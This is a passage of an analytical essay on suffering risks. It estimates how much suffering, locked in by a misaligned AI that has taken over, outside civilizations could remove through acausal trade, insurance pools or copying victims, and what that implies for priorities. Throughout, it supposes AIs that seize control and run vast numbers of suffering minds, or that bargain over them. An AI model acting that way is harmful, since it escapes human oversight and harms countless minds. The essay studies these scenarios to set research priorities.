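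One commenter called the method "an algorithmic trick without ethical value". Turchin answered that total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, was not designed to account for how long suffering lasts, and that the method offers any particular sufferer a way out. He added that being saved from agony may be the happiest moment of a life, like hearing that one's cancer is cured, so the rescue also increases total happiness. The commenter replied that the rescuer could get the same benefit by creating happy people, or people who falsely believe that someone has just saved them.

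*You Only Live Twice* answers a similar objection about reviving the dead. It argues that we look after terminally ill people, even though having new, healthy children would be cheaper, because we have bonds with people who already exist. But looking after a patient makes that patient better off, whereas copying a victim helps the victim only if the copy is the same person, which is the point in dispute.

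Turchin also hopes that cruel AIs would become rarer if they knew they would lose their victims. That loss might deter a sadist who wants particular people to stay in pain, but it would not lower the welfare AI's score.

The proposal's value therefore depends on what one wants to improve. Someone who wants to minimize total suffering gains nothing from it. A total utilitarian gains 1,000 happy moments, but they would be worth just as much if they didn't follow a painful one. Someone who cares about average welfare, or about the share of measure in which minds suffer, also gains, but any other happy minds would do as well. There is a reason to copy the victims in particular only if one cares about what each victim should expect to happen to her, and only if memory makes the copies her continuations and their number determines her chance of finding herself one of them.

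The happy moments might not add value in proportion to their number. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines 100 identical simulations of our world. Their owners can keep one for certain, or take a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100. Dai would keep the one, because extra identical copies seem to add little value. One commenter asks whether it would be pointless to copy a person who is about to fall painfully into a black hole. Another replies that the copy's continued life has value but doesn't lessen what happens to the person who falls.

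Turchin himself warns that a mistake in a project that deals so closely with suffering could cause s-risks, and that nobody should make an AI adopt the project until the AI is superintelligent and has proved benevolent. He also expects that winning a contest of copies would take almost all the resources of the observable universe. Even if the rescuers knew which minds to copy, they would have to run 10²⁸ minds to give each of the welfare AI's 10²⁵ minds 1,000 copies for a single moment. By comparison, the acausal payment in the earlier example took 6 × 10²³ minds, and the original victims would stop suffering if the AI accepted it.

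## How much suffering outside rescue could remove

Nobody has published an estimate of how much locked-in suffering outsiders could remove. Copying the victims would remove none of it, and a fleet can't undo what the victims suffered before it arrived. Payments could relieve minds from the first day, but the people who have quantified them were asking whether an AI that had taken over would let humans live.

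Most of those numbers come from the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, where Nate Soares and Ryan Greenblatt argued about how much distant civilizations might give up to keep humans alive. James Faville, an independent s-risk researcher, added his own figures.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, summarising Greenblatt's argument | A trillionth | Share of the universe that would go to a civilization that lost control of its AI |
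| Greenblatt | One part in 100 million | Share of all resources that evolved life might offer to stop AIs from killing strangers |
| Greenblatt | 35%, or 20% on Soares's view of the risk | Chance that insurance schemes matter for human survival |
| Faville | 30% | Chance that humanity largely survives a misaligned AI through an insurance trade, if nothing cheaper has saved it |
| Faville | 15% | Chance that it survives through something like ECL |
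| Faville | 10% | Chance that it survives through similar schemes that differ more from ECL |

Faville calls his credences rough and doesn't combine them. Adding them would double-count the cases where two schemes both work. If all three applied to the same situation and were independent, the chance that at least one works would be about 46 per cent.

Some of the reasoning about human survival also applies to suffering, because buyers would still have to exist, find the right AI and offer it enough. But the amount needed is different. Human survival needs only one planet, so once an offer passes that low threshold, a larger one makes little difference. With suffering, each increase in the offer to the welfare AI relieves more minds until it has covered them all.

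The motive also differs. People would take out survival insurance to protect themselves and their families, but nearly all of the welfare AI's victims come into existence after it takes over, so whoever trades for their relief has to care about strangers. Soares and Greenblatt both think kindness is more likely than insurance to save humans, which is mildly encouraging. Faville also says that reducing the measure of terrible scenarios seems a higher priority to him than raising the share of good ones.

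### The insurance argument

Soares restates Greenblatt's argument roughly as follows:

1. A civilization doesn't yet know whether it will keep control of its AI. It is willing to give up a millionth of its resources if it succeeds in order to have a trillionth spent on it if it fails.
2. If it succeeds, it searches the multiverse for civilizations that failed but would have done the same for others.
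3. It pays the AIs that defeated them to keep them alive.
4. One such civilization in a thousand succeeds. Distance, transaction costs and the need to outbid competitors reduce the value of the payment by another factor of a thousand.

A failed civilization can then expect 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or a trillionth, of the universe. If the reachable universe has 15 billion galaxies with 100 billion planets each, this share is about 1.5 billion planets, far more than the survivors of one planet would need.

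If the welfare AI gave up a trillionth of its score instead, it could treat one mind in 30 billion decently. That is about 330 trillion of its 10²⁵ minds, or about 40,000 times the present human population, but almost all the suffering would remain. Greenblatt's more generous figure assumes that evolved life controls 1 per cent of all resources and gives away a millionth of that share. Even if nothing were lost along the way, this donation would relieve one mind in 3 million.

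Greenblatt illustrates the pool with three planets. Each has an even chance of losing to its AI, independently of the others, and each species would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying. If they agree to rescue one another, a species dies only if all three lose, so its risk falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Suppose two planets lose, their AIs resemble the welfare AI, and the winner splits its thousandth between them. Each AI could then treat at most about one mind in 60 decently.

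### Failures that come together

An insurance pool works badly if its members all make claims at once. Soares thinks this is likely, because in many of the worlds where humans lose, controlling an AI may be too hard for any civilization like ours. Pooling with equally unprepared aliens therefore wouldn't help much.

If 1,000 civilizations each have a 15 per cent chance of success and their fates are independent, about 150 succeed and 850 fail, so each successful civilization has to provide the resources to rescue between five and six others. If their fates are correlated, there might instead be a 15 per cent chance that the problem is easy and nearly all succeed, and an 85 per cent chance that it is hard and only one does. In the hard case, that one civilization has to provide the resources to rescue the other 999.

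The winner can easily compensate the losers if each needs one planet. But if every losing AI must be compensated for 3 per cent of a territory as large as the winner's, the winner would need 30 times the territory it owns. If the AIs' fates are independent, each winner could compensate the losers with about 17 per cent of its territory.

Greenblatt argues that even on Soares's pessimistic view, more than one similar civilization in a thousand should survive in the worst tenth of cases, and that this is easily enough. He may be right about survival, but the same ratio is far too low to satisfy an AI that wants 3 per cent of everything.

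Unlike survival insurers, benefactors who care only about suffering can ignore AIs that cause none. If only one failure in 100 produces something like the welfare AI, the lone winner has to compensate about ten AIs instead of 999. Compensating those ten would take 30 per cent of its territory.

Soares also doubts that the stronger civilizations would join the pool. He compares the weaker ones to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who wants to share an insurance policy with healthy people. The smoker argues that nobody knew who would have a tumour until they looked, and the others answer that they don't smoke. Soares thinks the smoker has to rely on charity. Greenblatt replies that the smoker could have joined at age ten. A civilization that still gives itself a 15 per cent chance of success might well end up helping others, so it has something to offer in return.

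### How quickly branch weight falls

The share of quantum branches in which humanity succeeds may be much smaller than the odds of success people quote. Soares distinguishes this share from our uncertainty about whether humanity will succeed. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the facts of computer science allow a civilization to muddle through. Depending on those facts, either nearly every branch succeeds or hardly any does, so 50% odds don't mean that half the branches succeed.

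Philosophers call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't calculated the twentieth digit of pi may think it equally likely to be odd or even, but the digit is the same in every branch. Physical uncertainty is about events, such as quantum coin tosses, that turn out differently in different branches.

If humanity fails in almost every branch, success may depend on a series of lucky quantum events. If each has even odds, each one halves the weight of the branches in which humanity succeeds. If success requires 75 such events, that weight is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. The table shows what the successful branches could get by trading everything they own, assuming that each of their galaxies has 100 billion stars and that the AI weighs branches by measure.

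| Coincidences needed | Weight of successful branches | Stars they could buy | Welfare AI's minds they could relieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | All |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3% |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1 in 32 million |
| 75 | 1 in 4 × 10²² | 0.04 | 1 in 10²¹, or about 9,000 minds |

Soares chose 75 because that is roughly where the successful branches can no longer trade for one star. He didn't offer it as an estimate of our situation. With six coincidences, the successful branches already can't secure decent treatment for every mind. If only one failure in 100 causes suffering, they have a hundredth as many AIs to trade with and could relieve every mind as long as there are no more than 11 coincidences.

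Matolcsi and Greenblatt think the true weight is far above 2⁻⁷⁵, and they use Soares's career as evidence. Greenblatt supposes that Soares's existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in 10 billion. If the effect were much smaller, perhaps he should have worked on something else. Quantum chance helped determine whether he or a sibling was born, so one random event about 35 years ago changed the risk by trillions of times 2⁻⁷⁵. As recently as ten years ago, chance could have determined whether he lost a week's work to illness, which by the same reasoning would change the risk by one in 10 trillion.

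Greenblatt admits that this argument is messy. The one in 10 billion is an average over everything Soares might be wrong about. Soares's work could make most of its difference in worlds where the computer science turns out to be easy, and almost none in worlds where success needs a long run of luck. So the argument doesn't rule out that successful branches have a tiny weight in the worlds that need rescue. Even if it did, that wouldn't help the welfare AI's victims much, because successful branches with a weight of one in 10 billion could relieve at most one mind in 300 million.

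The answer also depends on how far back we look. Soares agrees that 75 coincidences 50 years ago would very likely have been enough to produce a population that succeeded. But the people in those branches would be strangers to us, with many other lost populations to save. This is a problem for insurance between near copies, who each want to save people like themselves. An altruist who wants less suffering doesn't mind whose descendants are suffering, so she cares about the total weight of all benefactors relative to that of all the AIs that cause suffering.

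Soares also applied his entropy objection to these payments. He guessed that survivors might easily lack 1,000 bits of the information they need to identify the civilizations that really fell, which would divide each payment by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Matolcsi persuaded him that this argument was wrong while they were settling the terms of their bet. Survivors could, for example, watch for young civilizations in their own territory and use them as the sample. Soares still expects aliens to act more on whim than on contract, but he conceded that the share who honour such a contract isn't vanishingly small.

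### Buyers who use the earlier odds

Faville doubts that the 2⁻⁷⁵ calculation matters for updateless traders. Such a trader can keep using the odds from before it learned which civilizations succeed. On Soares's view, humanity had about a 15 per cent chance of building a friendly AI. An updateless trader would value that AI's resources at 15 per cent of their full worth, even after working out that the AI almost never exists.

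The trader would still take account of a civilization's physical history up to roughly the present. That history and certain logical facts together determine whether the civilization succeeds, but neither does alone. The trader would ignore the logical facts, which is like ignoring a digit of pi.

Faville suggests that a trader might want to deal with partners who may turn out not to exist. Some of them are so keen to avoid failure that they offer very good terms, and a larger pool of partners lets the trader pick the best offers. The trader will sometimes give something up and get nothing back, so the terms have to compensate it for that risk. It could also use what it gains to trade with other updateless agents.

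Under the branch-weight calculation with 75 coincidences, buyers could relieve about 9,000 minds. At odds of 15 to 85, a friendly AI with an equal territory could in principle compensate the welfare AI for treating all of them decently by offering about 17 per cent of that territory. But the minds it offers would exist almost entirely in worlds that the welfare AI knows have almost no weight. An AI that wants minds with perfect reports to exist in reality would refuse the offer.

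Soares argues that even an updateless agent shouldn't ignore a fact just because someone asks it to. It should compare what it gains by ignoring the fact with what it could gain by using it. He thinks a civilization's competence is so closely tied to its reasoning that it would lose more than it gained by ignoring facts about that competence. Faville answers that the traders would be the AIs that civilizations build. An AI needn't reason badly just because its makers did, and it can set aside facts about their competence without seriously impairing its own reasoning.

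He also lists reasons why an updateless AI might still decline. It might have better offers or find our friendly AI too difficult to locate. It might also dislike what the friendly AI asks for, or find that what it is offered in return comes with too many restrictions. He isn't sure how many AIs from Earth would become updateless. He took all this into account in reaching 30 per cent, but that figure is for human survival, for which the friendly AI would need to offer much less than for the relief of 10²⁵ minds.

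### Competing bids and uncertain partners

Other buyers may want the same AI's resources. In Soares's example, an AI in another doomed branch would turn two of its own planets into paperclips if a paperclip AI turned one planet into staples. Surviving humans who wanted that planet would have to outbid the other AI. Their ability to do so depends on how the paperclip AI weighs different branches, how soon it has enough paperclips and who else is bidding.

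Greenblatt replies that some bids don't conflict with the others. For instance, several buyers can each have a copy of the same uploaded person. Bids to relieve suffering could also be compatible with many others, since a buyer who wants the welfare AI to carve a monument into one moon doesn't need its minds to suffer.

Successful rival bids could even do harm. Suppose a staple AI wants some of the welfare AI's computers melted down for metal, and offers to build 1.1 million minds with perfect reports for every million the welfare AI gives up. Contented minds take 3 per cent more computation, and the staple AI has no reason to use it, so it would build frightened ones. The deal would move the suffering elsewhere and increase it by a tenth.

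Uncertainty about who exists reduces trade further. Stuart Armstrong, who has written a series of posts on acausal trade, calls this a "double decrease". An agent that doubts its partner exists expects less in return, so it offers less. The partner has the same doubts and also offers less.

Suppose two AIs can each do ten favours for the other. The giver loses 1 unit on each favour, and the receiver gains 10 units from the first, 9 from the second, and so on down to 1 from the tenth. Each AI does a favour only if the value of the matching favour from its partner, multiplied by the chance that the partner exists, is more than 1.

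| Chance that the partner exists | Favours each AI does | Value each expects to receive | Value expected if both still did nine favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 54 | 54 |
| 50% | 8 | 26 | 27 |
| 20% | 5 | 8 | 10.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |

The last column shows the first decrease, which comes from the chance that nobody is there to do the favours. The second comes from the favours that each side stops offering. At 10 per cent, all trade ends.

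Trade with the welfare AI would end sooner as doubt grew. In the earlier example, the AI needed at least 3 × 10²³ extra minds, and the benefactor was willing to build up to 9 × 10²³. If the AI thinks there is only an even chance that the benefactor exists, it needs an offer of at least 6 × 10²³. If the benefactor has the same doubt about the AI, it will build at most 4.5 × 10²³, so there is no deal. If each were 60 per cent confident that the other exists, they could barely reach a deal, because the AI would need 5 × 10²³ and the benefactor would build up to 5.4 × 10²³.

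This problem is milder in a very large universe, because both kinds of AI almost certainly exist somewhere in it. Each must still estimate how much weight its partners have, and a small weight lowers its offers in the same way as a small probability that they exist.

### A combined estimate

In a rough model, the expected share of suffering that buyers remove is the product of five numbers: the chance that buyers exist, the chance that they can identify the case, the chance that they want to pay, the chance that the AI will sell, and the share of its minds whose price the buyers can meet. We estimate each number assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The inputs below are illustrative.

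| | Hopeful | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers exist | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| They can identify the case | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| They want to pay | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The AI will sell | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Share of minds whose price they can meet | 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| **Expected share of suffering removed** | **About 7%** | **About 8 × 10⁻¹⁵** |

In the hopeful case, the buyers have as much weight and territory as the AIs that cause suffering, and spend 5 per cent of it. An AI that wants one and a half times its loss asks for 4.5 per cent, so the buyers can relieve every mind. The sceptical case uses the figure of one trillionth from the insurance argument, which is enough to relieve one mind in 30 billion.

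Most of the difference between the sceptical and hopeful cases comes from the price. The share of minds whose price the buyers can meet is 30 billion times larger in the hopeful case, while the product of the other four numbers is only 270 times larger. Changing just that share in the sceptical column to its hopeful value raises the expected reduction to one part in 4,000, compared with about two parts in a trillion if we change the other four instead.

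Generosity is the largest factor in that gap, because buyers in the hopeful case spend 50,000 times as large a share of their resources as those in the sceptical case. Branch weight accounts for a factor of 1,000, and transaction costs and competition together account for nearly 700. With 75 coincidences, branch weight would matter far more than any other factor. But even if buyers had as much branch weight as the AIs and lost nothing to transaction costs or competition, spending a millionth of their resources would relieve only one mind in 30,000.

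Once buyers can offer enough, the AI's willingness to sell is what most limits the expected reduction in suffering. The hopeful case gave it a probability of only 0.3, because the AI might reason causally or count only the minds in its own register. If the AI were certain to sell, the expected reduction would rise from about 7 per cent to 22.5 per cent.

The two results also differ in how many minds would get relief. The first is a 7 per cent chance that all of them would. The sceptical result is a one in 4,000 chance that one mind in 30 billion would. On average, the sceptical result means relief for about 80 billion of the welfare AI's minds, but the most likely number is zero.

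These figures leave out any suffering that the buyers cause, for example by attracting extortionists. If failed threats added 1 per cent to the total, rescue would still give a net reduction of nearly 6 per cent in the hopeful case. In the sceptical case, the same threats would create over a trillion times as much suffering as the buyers removed.

The model also covers only an AI that loses 3 per cent by treating its minds decently. If an AI could switch to a painless design at almost no loss, even a millionth of the buyers' resources might be enough. Conversely, a gift that seems enormous to its recipients may be a tiny share of what the AI controls, as in Bostrom's calculation, where humans get a thousand galaxies from a much larger territory.

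### What infinite worlds do to the sums

If the universe is infinite and varied enough, there are certainly buyers somewhere, so we could set the model's first number to 1. But if there are infinitely many victims both before and after a rescue, subtracting one total from the other gives no definite answer.

Comparing shares doesn't avoid the problem unless we also have a rule for the order in which we count victims. If we list one relieved victim, then one unrelieved, and repeat this forever, half the victims on the list are relieved. We could instead list two unrelieved victims after each relieved one, and then only a third would be relieved. The second list would still include all the same victims, because neither group ever runs out.

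The share of suffering that outside rescue could remove depends on the measure used, such as counting the victims within a sphere and letting the sphere grow. Matolcsi isn't sure that simply counting simulated and real worlds is valid in an infinite universe, and hopes that people will understand this better in future. Greenblatt expects a solution that assigns something like weight to different places, so that buyers would have to offer more in trade to change what happens in places with more weight. He accepts that people may disagree about the weights.

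Such a disagreement can prevent a trade even when both sides know all the same facts. If the welfare AI gives the benefactor's branches a hundredth of the weight of its own, it values 100 contented minds there as much as one at home. The benefactor might offer 6 × 10²³ minds and think this was twice the necessary amount, but the AI would value them only as much as 6 × 10²¹ minds at home, a fiftieth of what it would lose.

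If the AI has agreed in a trade to treat 1 per cent of its minds decently, it could instead use quantum coin tosses to treat all of them decently in 1 per cent of branches. Weighted by the measure of each branch, this would reduce suffering by the same amount. Soares imagines an AI doing something similar with insured humans, letting them live on in so few branches that they could hardly expect to find themselves there.

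Matolcsi also considers civilizations that don't know how large their universe is relative to others. Each could promise to help those in smaller universes, hoping that someone in a larger one will do the same for it. If the number of levels is finite, the arrangement may fail when the civilizations in the largest universe discover that nobody above them can help them. If there is always a larger universe, no civilization is in that position, but Matolcsi doesn't know how to add up what everyone would gain.

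Faville mentions a case in which traders would find almost nobody to rescue. Suppose that every mathematical structure exists as a real world, and that so many worlds look as promising to a trader as ours that even an infinite list couldn't include them all. Suppose also that the traders with most of the resources are infinite in number but would all fit in such a list, and that each can simulate only a limited number of worlds. Then the chance that any of them would simulate our world and identify the suffering in it is infinitesimal.

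## What possible rescue implies for work on suffering risks

If outsiders would remove a share *r* of locked-in suffering anyway, preventing that suffering is worth 1 − *r* times as much as it would be with no rescuers. At the hopeful estimate of about 7 per cent, prevention keeps 93 per cent of its value. At the sceptical estimate, the reduction is too small to notice.

Prevention also frees the resources that rescuers would have used. If they use a share *f* of those resources to help other victims, and relieve as much suffering per unit, prevention is worth 1 − *r* + *fr*.

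| Share removed anyway (*r*) | Rescuers spend the savings on something else (*f* = 0) | Half goes to other victims (*f* = 0.5) | All goes to other victims (*f* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 50.5% | 100% |

In the last column, the rescuers have a fixed budget and more victims than they can help. Preventing one case lets them relieve another, so prevention loses no value even when *r* is 99 per cent. The discount is large only if rescue nearly always works and the rescuers have more resources than they can use on victims.

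Someone who thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0 or 99 per cent should use the average, which cuts the value of prevention by about half. That is a modest correction, since nobody knows to within a factor of two how much any project reduces the risk of locked-in suffering.

However, an average *r* can mislead when it covers different kinds of AI. Suppose half of all locked-in suffering comes from AIs that no trade can stop, and the other half from AIs that rescuers stop through trade nine times in ten. The average *r* is 45 per cent, but preventing the first kind of AI keeps its full value, while preventing the second kind keeps only a tenth.

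### Whether rival causes lose more

The discount for possible rescue changes priorities only if it differs between causes. Securing human survival may require fewer resources than relieving suffering, because humanity needs only one planet to survive. Faville put the chance that an insurance trade saves humanity from a misaligned AI at 30 per cent. If we use that figure for survival and 7 per cent for suffering, work on survival keeps 70 per cent of its value and work on suffering keeps 93 per cent. The value of work on suffering relative to work on survival then rises by about a third.

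This applies to someone who wants to save the people alive now. Others value survival mainly because our descendants might fill galaxies with good lives, and an insurance trade would give them back only one planet. Their cause loses much of its value only if another civilization would use those galaxies about as well as we would. Helping people or animals who suffer today needs no discount, because nobody expects outsiders to reach them in time.

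### Common altruists and rare ones

On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the post *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth* asks what people working on AI safety should do if alien civilizations are common and about as good as ours. One commenter thinks the most important factor is whether the aliens are altruistic. For illustration, the commenter gives Earth a 40 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence with good values and a 1 per cent chance of producing one that causes suffering indefinitely and never accepts an acausal trade.

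In the commenter's first case, altruistic superintelligences outnumber the AIs that cause suffering but would stop as part of a trade. The altruists then probably trade with every willing AI, leaving none for an additional altruist to trade with. The best thing Earth can do is reduce its 1 per cent chance of producing an AI that refuses all trades. In the second case, there are too few altruists to trade with every willing AI. Adding one then relieves victims whom nobody else would have helped. Preventing an AI that would have traded also matters, because no altruist would have been available to trade with it.

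The table shows how many territories' worth of suffering each change removes if 100 AIs would trade and each altruist has the resources to trade with one of them.

| Change | 120 altruists | 60 altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Add one altruist | 0 | 1 |
| Prevent one AI that would sell | 0 | 1 |
| Prevent one AI that would never sell | 1 | 1 |

Preventing an AI that would never sell is equally valuable whether altruists are rare or common, so people can work on it without knowing which is true. It isn't necessarily the best choice, though, because Earth is much less likely to produce such an AI than an altruist. Halving the 1 per cent chance of such an AI removes 0.005 territories' worth of suffering in expectation. Raising the chance of an altruist from 40 to 41 per cent removes 0.01 if altruists are rare and nothing if they are common. If both cases are equally likely, the two efforts are equally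 valuable.

The commenter adds that only the ratio of altruists to sellers matters in this model, not the density of civilizations. They are unsure how much such considerations should count, and would probably keep working on giving AI good values either way. That work can both prevent a source of locked-in suffering and create a potential rescuer.

### The two tails of humanity's effect

In the comment, Earth's AI may rescue others or may itself need to be stopped. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* builds a general argument on these two possibilities. Most discussions of s-risks consider only how much suffering humanity might cause. The Center adds a second tail to the distribution, made up of futures in which humanity greatly reduces suffering, largely by preventing alien civilizations from causing it.

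The Center's simple model has *N* civilizations that together cause *S* units of suffering. If nothing we know sets humanity apart, we should expect it to cause *S*/*N*. But individual civilizations could cause much more or less than this average. The Center compares this with people's effects on animals. A random person probably adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but animal advocates reduce it, and people who enjoy cruelty may add far more than most.

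The size of the second tail depends on whether humanity will have neighbouring civilizations. The Center points out that even if humanity is alone today, others may arise later. If none ever do, the tail is smaller but still exists, because humans might reduce suffering through acausal trade or by preventing the creation of new universes.

The Center expects humanity to cause more suffering than it prevents, and the discount *r* roughly measures the gap. If *N* civilizations would cause a total of *T* without any rescue, and rescuers remove *rT*, the average civilization causes *T*/*N* and relieves *rT*/*N*. Even if *r* is 7 per cent, the hopeful figure, the average civilization relieves only about a fourteenth of what it causes. The Center's second tail is somewhat larger than this, because it also includes suffering that humans would prevent by settling a region before a crueller civilization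 did.

The risk that humanity causes suffering and the chance that it relieves suffering can support opposite priorities. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of causing 10 units of suffering, a 5 per cent chance of relieving 4, and otherwise no effect. On average it adds 0.8 units. A project that makes humanity a tenth more likely to survive, and changes nothing else, raises both chances by a tenth and adds 0.08 units. A project that moves one percentage point from the worst outcome to the rescuing one removes 0.14 units. The Center therefore favours work such as improving human values and cooperation, which should help whether we end up causing suffering or relieving it.

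The Center also argues that the quality of our future may matter more than whether we have one. If Finnveden is right that other civilizations will take most of the reachable universe, nearly the same amount of space will be settled with or without us. So unless we know that our civilization would be better than average, the safer course is to improve it. The Center thinks this may hold even for classical utilitarians, who count happiness as well as suffering.

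*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues for similar priorities without relying on aliens. It criticises Bostrom's principle that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make every later period 5 per cent worse. Bostrom's principle favours the government, even though, if a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the government and 99 without it. The loss could be even greater for someone who cares mainly about suffering, because an authoritarian government might allow more suffering.

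### Whether rescue is a reason to keep humanity alive

An extinct civilization can't rescue anyone, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, use this as an argument for preventing extinction that applies even to people who care much more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness. If the universe already contains much that is bad, and humanity's descendants could improve it, their survival may do more good than harm.

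They offer a calculation with inputs that they call wild guesses:

- There is a 20 per cent chance that, on reflection, we would find that the universe is already full of things we care about.
- In that case, future agents would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing existing harm.
- Future agents would spend 40 times as much on doing good as on deliberately doing harm.
- A unit of resources can create as much harm as it can remove.

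Multiplying the first two figures shows that about 5 per cent of the relevant resources would go to reducing existing harm. About 2.5 per cent would go to creating new harm, so humanity's descendants would remove twice as much harm as they created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because the existing harm might run out before the altruists had used their quarter.

The calculation omits a larger problem, which is unintended harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves point out that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects. The advantage would disappear if by-products such as the suffering of workers added as much harm as another 2.5 per cent of the resources could create, or if altruists spent less than about 13 per cent of their resources on existing harm. If they spent only 5 per cent, future agents would create about two and a half times as much harm as they removed.

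Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that if humans die out, other species on Earth, or aliens, may settle space instead. The values we would hold on reflection probably depend partly on human culture and brains, so we should expect to like these settlers' choices less than our descendants'. Someone who expects human expansion to be bad should then oppose it less, because the alternative may be worse. But several readers of a draft said their considered values wouldn't depend on being human, which weakens this argument.

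Tomasik calculated how likely alien colonization must be for colonization from Earth to reduce expected suffering. Suppose that alien colonization causes 1 unit of suffering, and colonization guided by human values causes half a unit. Tomasik gave a probability of 0.5 that a rogue AI or evolutionary pressures would displace human values, making colonization from Earth as bad as the alien kind. The expected suffering from Earth's colonization is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75 units. If we stay at home and aliens come with probability *P*, the expected suffering is *P* units. Colonization from Earth is therefore better only if *P* is above 75 per cent, and Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident.

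The threshold depends on how much suffering rogue AIs cause. In a second version, Tomasik assumes that aliens lose control as often as humans do. If rogue AIs cause no suffering, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If they cause nine times as much as an ordinary alien civilization, which is possible for something like the welfare AI, it rises to 95 per cent. Human kindness then makes little difference, because most of the suffering comes from rogue AIs, which nobody's kindness influences.

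Finnveden's simulations predict a crowded universe but fall slightly short of Tomasik's original threshold. The relevant space is the 5 per cent that would still be empty when ships from Earth arrived, and other civilizations would eventually take around 70 per cent of that. On these figures, colonization from Earth causes 0.75 units and staying at home allows 0.70.

Tomasik's formula leaves out any rescue by humans. Let *g* be the suffering elsewhere that our descendants relieve if human values stay in control. Colonization from Earth then adds 0.75 − 0.5*g* units in total. With *P* at 70 per cent, colonization is better if *g* is above 0.1, or a tenth of the suffering an alien colonization causes. With *P* at 25 per cent, *g* would have to be above 1. So Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument could reverse Tomasik's conclusion, but only if future humans actively rescue victims and can reach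 many of them by ship or trade.

Tomasik puts the chance that human colonization increases suffering at about 70 per cent, before counting any gains from compromise. He still recommends that people who want to reduce suffering accept expansion in return for stronger safeguards against suffering, which could also make our descendants more likely to help victims elsewhere. If they tried to obstruct expansion instead, they would have a tiny chance of success, and others would come to see them as enemies.

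### If others would fill the gap

Maxime Riché's 2025 series on alien civilizations, which opens with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, goes further in estimating what would be lost if humans never left Earth. Riché separates the hypothesis that other civilizations would take most of the resources ours would have used from the hypothesis that they would produce about as much value from each unit of resources. If both are true, whether humanity expands makes little difference to the total value produced, and what matters is how well it behaves if it does expand.

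Riché estimates that other civilizations would recover at least 84 per cent of our resources, and assumes they would produce 90 per cent as much value from them as we would. Together these figures imply that others would replace about 75 per cent of the value we would have produced, so preventing extinction would have only about a quarter of the long-term value it would have if no one else used those resources. Like Finnveden's estimate, the 84 per cent figure comes from giving more weight to universes with many civilizations.

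That figure is above Tomasik's 75 per cent threshold, but Riché's other estimate raises the threshold, because we gain less by arriving first if civilizations are more alike. If human-guided colonization caused 90 per cent as much suffering as the alien kind instead of half as much, colonization from Earth would cause 0.95 units and be better only if *P* were above 95 per cent.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a later part of the series, suggests that spacefaring civilizations may be alike because the agents who shape them have come through similar filters, including a series of races in which the winner takes nearly everything. This selection would narrow the range of values those agents could have. One critic replied that people can steer the human future towards the best outcomes but have no such control over aliens. Riché answered that the hypothesis is about what we should expect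 from each civilization, not how much difference one more person's effort would make. He is very unsure how humans and aliens compare, and his 80 per cent range is that aliens would produce between a quarter and twice as much value per unit of resources as humans.

Riché also built a model in which an expanding civilization with good values is worth 1 and a misaligned AI is worth 0. In his optimistic scenario, there is an even chance that our AI has good values, and half of the misaligned AIs never expand. The table applies his formulas to the same small change in probability for each kind of work, ignoring differences in difficulty.

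| Change | Value if nobody else would use the space | Value if others would supply 75% of what we would |
|---|---|---|
| Make it likelier that a civilization from Earth expands | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Make a misaligned AI less likely to expand | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make whatever expands likelier to have good values | 1 | 1 |

Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding becomes valuable in the last column because aliens would put the space to better use. One reply to *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth* argues that if aliens are about as good as we are, a misaligned AI that spreads through space is much worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone, because the AI keeps the aliens out. It recommends building AIs with fail-safes that prevent them from expanding if attempts to give them good values fail.

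For work on suffering, the model assigns misaligned AIs too high a value. The welfare AI would fill its territory with suffering, which is worse than leaving it empty, so preventing its expansion has value in both columns. This remains true even if the aliens who take the space cause some suffering, as long as they cause less than an AI that uses the output of all its stars to run frightened minds.

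### The danger of relying on a cure

Turchin proposed rescuing victims by copying them, aiming to show that s-risks are curable at least in theory. He concluded that the possibility of s-risks shouldn't stop people from advancing AI. But the possibility of a cure implies only that *r* is above zero. His method also leaves the original victims suffering, so it adds nothing to *r* when *r* is measured as a share of total suffering.

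Even if outside rescue could end locked-in suffering, it would rarely change whether caution is worthwhile. Suppose delaying AI development would do twice as much good as harm, with all the good coming from preventing locked-in suffering. The delay remains worthwhile until *r* reaches 50 per cent. At 7 per cent, the prospect of rescue reverses the decision only for delays whose benefit exceeds their harm by less than about 7.5 per cent.

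Turchin lists drawbacks of his own scheme that are also reasons not to rely on it. The benevolent AIs might lose their contest with the cruel ones. The resources they spend on it could have created much happier people instead. By taking nearly everything in reach, they might also prevent alien civilizations from ever arising. He suggests that people could protect themselves from s-risks by investing in a benevolent AI that wants to save those who suffer. Someone who follows that advice can't simply advance AI as fast as possible.

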